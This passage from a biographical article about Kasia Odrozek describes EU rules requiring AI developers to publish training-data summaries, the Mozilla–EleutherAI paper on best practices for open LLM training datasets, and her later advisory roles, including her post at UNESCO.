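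The AI Office released its template on 24 July 2025. In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Warso claimed some influence on it. The official notice recognises the same range of interests beyond copyright as the blueprint, and the form covers every stage of training and sorts data sources in much the same way. It is hard to check whether the AI Office took these features from the blueprint, because it finished the template in private.

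It dropped much of the detail. Companies may give the size of their data in broad ranges, say little about licensed material and describe their filtering in general terms. For scraped material, the AI Office asks for the top 10% of domains, nominally more than the blueprint's 5%, but "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable". Warso objected that a company could read this as a single list for all types of content. If most of the material is text, the sites that supplied the images might not appear. If the company ranks sites by file size, video sites could just as easily keep text sites off the list.

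The duty took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce it. During that year, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and described its training data in broad categories such as "AI-generated synthetic data", which Open Future criticised in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. Gahntz, still at Mozilla, co-wrote *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), which examined the first summaries. The three researchers searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They did find four from smaller developers and a Microsoft document that resembled the template.

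They graded all five on 242 points. The Swiss model family Apertus did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document got a D and an F. Asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The grades measure how well a company fills in the template, so they can't show whether a closed model's summary is true.

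Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents and corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU had postponed other parts of the Act, but not this one. By then AI Accountability Lab, whose researchers had worked with Gahntz on the earlier assessment, had found 39 summaries, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral, and believed that about 20 were missing. The summaries averaged around a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No company had named the websites it crawled, so the argument over how to rank those websites hasn't mattered yet.

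The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission also asked about copyright, Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Warso had warned that companies might claim this later deadline for new models by presenting them as updates of old ones. A related problem has already come up with newer models. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and AI Accountability Lab could not tell whether they count as one model or two under the law.

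## The open datasets paper, departure from Mozilla and independent work

Companies that must publish a summary of their training data can keep it vague, and those that fear lawsuits have good reason to. In 2024 Mozilla and EleutherAI instead tried to help developers build datasets that they could safely publish in full. Odrozek was one of the project's four leaders, and it is her last documented project as a Mozilla director.

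### From the Dataset Convening to the paper

On 11 June 2024, the two organisations brought 30 people who build or study open datasets to Amsterdam for the Dataset Convening. Some came from companies such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Pleias, a French startup. Others were from non-profits such as Creative Commons, which writes the licences of that name. The group worked from case studies of EleutherAI's Common Pile, then unfinished, and Pleias' Common Corpus and YouTube-Commons.

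In its account of the meeting, Mozilla (2025) compared open datasets to early open-source software, whose developers had also struggled with quality, common standards and money. Shared documents had helped unite those developers, and Mozilla hoped to create something similar for datasets. The account lists Odrozek among the participants as director of Insights.

The meeting led to a paper, which Mozilla published in January 2025. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) lists 39 authors as four project leads, 13 top contributors and 22 contributors. The leads are Odrozek and Baack from Mozilla, and Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron from EleutherAI. Names are in alphabetical order within each group, and no section has a named author. Odrozek clearly helped run the project, but it is unclear how much of the text she wrote.

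### Lawsuits and secrecy

Google and Meta once described their models' training data fairly openly, for example for Google's T5 and Meta's first LLaMA. Baack and colleagues attribute much of the secrecy since then to copyright. Many companies train on text without the owners' permission. The EU and Japan allow this under certain conditions, but it is unclear whether it is legal in the United States. Writers and artists have sued, and developers often cite the threat of litigation as a reason to disclose less.

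The secrecy harms people not involved in the lawsuits, including the scientists and smaller companies that Mozilla and Open Future wanted the EU summaries to help. An auditor who finds a bias in a model can't trace it to the data. A large company can take the legal risk or pay hundreds of millions for exclusive licences, but a startup or university depends on datasets that others are willing to share.

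EleutherAI had experienced the problem itself. In 2020 it published its first big dataset, the Pile, and disclosed that it contained unlicensed text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Pile later drew takedown demands under US copyright law. A developer who had kept the same collection secret would probably have avoided them.

Baack and colleagues acknowledge, though, that lawsuits are only one of several causes of this secrecy. Mozilla's account of the meeting also mentions competitive pressure. Openly licensed data removes the legal reason for secrecy but not the commercial one, since a company that considers its choice of data an advantage will still want to hide it.

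### Three tiers of openness

People call very different datasets "open", so Baack and colleagues sort them into three tiers. Datasets in the first tier are replicable, which means their makers describe the sources and processing well enough for someone else to build a similar dataset, but don't release the data. One example is mC4, a multilingual relative of Google's C4. In the second tier, which includes the Pile, FineWeb and Dolma, anyone can also download the data. Datasets in the third tier, such as the Common Pile and Common Corpus, also have an open licence that covers both the dataset and every item in it.

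Dolma shows how easily people confuse the last two tiers. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, released this large collection of text under ODC-By, an open licence for databases. The licence covers only the institute's own rights, though many people believe it lets them reuse everything in the collection. In some countries, whoever collects and arranges material gains rights in the arrangement, and the institute can license those. The copyright in each document stays with its author. Similarly, the editor of a poetry anthology can let others copy the selection and order of the poems, but not the poems themselves.

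### What dataset builders and governments should do

Several of the paper's seven principles are about developers. LLM research should not be controlled by a few companies, others should be able to reproduce and check a dataset, and the data should remain usable for a long time. Other principles are that people whose words end up in the data should be able to state their wishes, see their languages and cultures represented, and get something in return. The Common Pile's builders, for example, transcribed YouTube videos and sent the transcripts to the channels.

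Much of the practical advice concerns metadata. When a crawler finds a link to a Creative Commons licence on a web page, the licence may cover the whole article or only a photograph the author has borrowed, and no software can reliably tell which. Following the instructions of Wikimedia's Attribution Generator produces this kind of page, so a correct picture credit can make copyrighted text look openly licensed. Baack and colleagues ask builders to record the address, licence and crawl date of every item and to keep this information throughout processing. This helps later users check a licence, but it can't resolve an ambiguity in the original page. Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand the 1,000 web domains that supplied the most text and kept only those on which everything had a Creative Commons licence.

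Finding out which old books are free to use takes even more work. For decades, US copyright owners had to renew their rights, and books whose owners failed to do so are now free to use, but there is no reliable list of them. EleutherAI had an LLM read old renewal records to match them with the original registrations. The model got 96.58% of titles and 97.20% of registration numbers right. A renewed book is wrongly classed as free only if both are wrong, and EleutherAI put the chance of this at 0.09%, or about 380 of 424,059 books. This assumes that the two errors are independent, but a badly scanned form could easily cause both. If every wrong number came with a wrong title, the same accuracy figures would mean almost 12,000 wrongly classed books.

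Baack and colleagues also want better preference signals, which are machine-readable statements of how others may use a work. Websites mostly rely on robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. The file can specify who may crawl a site but not how they may use the text, so many owners who object to commercial AI also block Common Crawl and the researchers who use it. A finer signal would let owners refuse one use and permit another, though it would still depend on crawler operators choosing to obey it.

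Documentation should cover the reasons for each filter as well as the code, because "high-quality data" has no fixed definition. A word list like the one Google used for C4 may remove medical articles about anatomy along with the pages it is meant to catch.

Two of the recommendations require government action. The first is a "safe harbor" that would give dataset builders time to correct a licensing mistake before facing legal consequences. This matters most to volunteer projects, which often have no lawyers and no legal entity to take responsibility. Baack and colleagues leave open how long the grace period should last and how the protection should work. A safe harbor that covered everyone would also help the largest companies, which need it least. The second recommendation is public funding, since a dataset that anyone can download for free earns its makers no money.

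### Letting people withdraw their data

Baack and colleagues admit that their advice on removal creates a conflict. They want people to be able to withdraw their data, but they also want researchers to be able to use an identical dataset over the years. Suppose one team trains a model on a dataset in January and another team trains a different model on it in June. If the dataset hasn't changed, any difference between the models must have another cause, such as their design. But if thousands of authors have withdrawn their texts in between, nobody can be sure whether the change in data caused the difference.

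In the case studies, EleutherAI wanted the Common Pile to become a standard dataset for comparing models and had no plans to change it after publication. Pleias, by contrast, wanted a community to keep correcting and expanding Common Corpus, much as volunteers do with Wikipedia.

As a compromise, the paper recommends that builders plan for removals from the start, label items so that they can find them again, document what they remove and urge users to switch to the latest version. Learning people's wishes before collecting anything is better still, because it avoids having to remove their texts later. Baack and colleagues also define a replicable dataset as one that others can rebuild in "substantially similar" form, which allows for some removals. They accept that certain material, such as recordings of living singers, may need restricted access.

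This would reduce the number of withdrawals, but it wouldn't remove the conflict, because repeating an old experiment exactly requires the old version, which still contains the text its author wanted to remove. Old versions often stay online anyway, and one of the paper's open questions is how to limit the harm they cause.

Baack and colleagues also acknowledge that openness alone does not make a dataset legal or ethical. Anyone could download the Pile, even though it included unlicensed text. Books from before 1929 are legal to copy in the United States, but some contain the prejudices of their time. Pleias did not filter openly licensed videos by content when it built YouTube-Commons. An open licence may not amount to consent either, since an author who chose one years ago agreed to reuse in general and may never have thought of AI.

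### Can open data train a good model?

In January 2025, Baack and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet trained a model "at a meaningful scale" on open-access and public domain data. They must have meant openly licensed data, because the Pile is open-access by their own definition and developers had already trained well-known models on it.

Even then, the claim depends on what counts as "meaningful", which they don't define. In the same paper, they mention that Pleias had trained models on an expanded Common Corpus, and that KL3M, a project with even stricter licensing rules, covered everything from data collection to model training. They apparently considered these models too small to count.

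The claim was out of date within five months. In June 2025, Kandpal and colleagues released the Common Pile, about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, computer code, old books and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. Five of them, including Biderman and Skowron, had also worked on the Mozilla paper. The team trained two models on the dataset, Comma v0.1-1T on one trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion. Each has seven billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. The models performed about as well as the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing power.

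This is good evidence against some leading AI companies' claim that nobody can train a capable LLM without unlicensed copyrighted text. The evidence is limited, however, because both Llama models date from 2023 and the comparison used their smallest versions. A much larger model needs much more text, and openly licensed text is scarce. Only about 15% of the papers in one of the largest archives of scientific preprints had a licence that the Common Pile could accept.

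With the release, Kandpal and colleagues also questioned the other datasets from the Amsterdam meeting. They left out YouTube-Commons for fear of "license laundering", in which someone uploads another person's work under an open licence, and instead picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. They criticised Common Corpus for not keeping full licensing information for every document and for using a catalogue of research papers known for inaccurate licences. If they are right, Common Corpus, one of the open datasets paper's two examples of the highest tier, falls short of that paper's advice on metadata.

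Kandpal and colleagues were judging a competitor. Both teams say they built the largest collection of its kind, and by Kandpal's figures the two are almost the same size, at 7.6 and 7.4 terabytes. In a controlled comparison, models trained on the Common Pile did better than models trained on Common Corpus, but Common Corpus covers more languages and has much less English, which may explain part of the difference. The teams still seem to have been on friendly terms. *Common Corpus* (2025), Pleias' release paper, thanks Mozilla and EleutherAI for helping with the collection. It also credits Wikimedia Deutschland, Odrozek's former employer, as a partner on the Wikipedia and Wikidata portions.

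Mozilla and EleutherAI ended their partnership in April 2025 by releasing two toolkits. One transcribes audio on the developer's own computer, so private recordings don't have to go to a company's server. The other converts PDFs, web pages and other documents into plain, consistently formatted text. Both address a practical problem described in the paper, that a lot of open material exists only in forms that are hard to train on. Mozilla's announcement (2025) does not mention Odrozek, who had left by then.

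### Leaving Mozilla

Odrozek seems to have left Mozilla around the turn of the year 2024–25. She was then writing as an "evangelist" for Next Generation Internet, a European Commission initiative, whose profile of her, dated 10 December 2024, still describes her as a leader at Mozilla who heads a team. Her biography for FOSDEM, a free software conference held in Brussels on 1 and 2 February 2025, lists the directorship as a past job and describes her as a consultant. Profiles are often out of date, and the one by the Global Solutions Initiative, *Katarzyna Odrozek*, has "Director of Insights" under her name but describes the job in the past tense. She may therefore have left before December, but probably not after the beginning of February.

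The Mozilla Foundation was cutting jobs at the time. In early November 2024 it confirmed that it would reduce its staff by 30%, and its executive director told employees that the advocacy and global programmes divisions would close, according to Engadget's *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff* (2024). A spokesperson would not say how many jobs were affected but said that advocacy was still central to the foundation's work, as Darmody (2024) reported in *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure*. Neither article mentions Odrozek or the Insights team, and she and Mozilla do not seem to have explained her departure publicly, so it may have been unrelated to the cuts.

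### Talks in 2025

Odrozek kept presenting the paper after she left Mozilla. She gave a 20-minute talk in FOSDEM's Mozilla track and a short talk with the same title at re:publica, where the programme listed her as an independent adviser. She presented the paper again on 18 November at the OFA Symposium, a conference on open technology, and joined a panel on open source and AI.

Her summaries of these talks reflect the field's progress. Her summary for FOSDEM's *Community Insights* repeats that no large, competitive model trained on open data existed yet. In *Community Insights* for re:publica, Odrozek wrote only that building one "remains difficult". By November, five months after the Common Pile's release, she called it hard work but "possible and necessary" in her abstract for the OFA Symposium.

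Odrozek went further than the paper in a keynote with Baack, *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, which the Open Source Initiative's *Deep Dive* (2025) schedules for 3 October. Baack argued that open models can help researchers understand closed ones because developers build both in similar ways. Odrozek thought this aim was too modest and wanted open projects to try out fairer ways of governing data.

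Her example was Mozilla Data Collective, a new platform on which the people who provide data decide who may use it, for what purpose and on what terms. This differs from the Common Pile's approach, because an author who has chosen an open licence cannot turn a company away. Odrozek acknowledged that it may sound contradictory to call restricted data open, but argued that unrestricted access can amount to exploitation when one side is much more powerful, and that openness can also mean documented origins and public rules. That is a reasonable defence of the platform, but such data would not count as openly licensed by the standard of the paper she had helped lead. An auditor might also need permission from the people whose data he wanted to check. There is no sign that Odrozek worked on the platform.

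### Advisory roles and UNESCO

Odrozek has also advised two funders on grants, the European AI & Society Fund and Germany's Prototype Fund. She served on the steering committee of the European AI & Society Fund, according to her FOSDEM biography. That fund pools money from 20 foundations and has awarded €13.6 million to organisations in 27 countries since 2020, according to its *About Us* page. The King Baudouin Foundation lists the Mozilla Foundation among the fund's backers, so Odrozek may have joined the committee as part of her job there. Her biographies describe both roles in the present tense in early 2025 and in the past tense by November.

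Her latest documented post is at UNESCO. According to her speaker page for the OFA Symposium, she leads its Business Council. The full name, the Business Council for Ethics of AI, appears in *Kasia Odrozek, UNESCO*, a faculty page from Elisava, a design school where she teaches AI ethics. The council is a network of companies that have committed to applying UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, and Odrozek's task is to turn the Recommendation's general principles into specific commitments. She probably took up the post in 2025, since re:publica still listed her only as an independent adviser earlier that year. It is unclear whether she is a UNESCO employee or a consultant.
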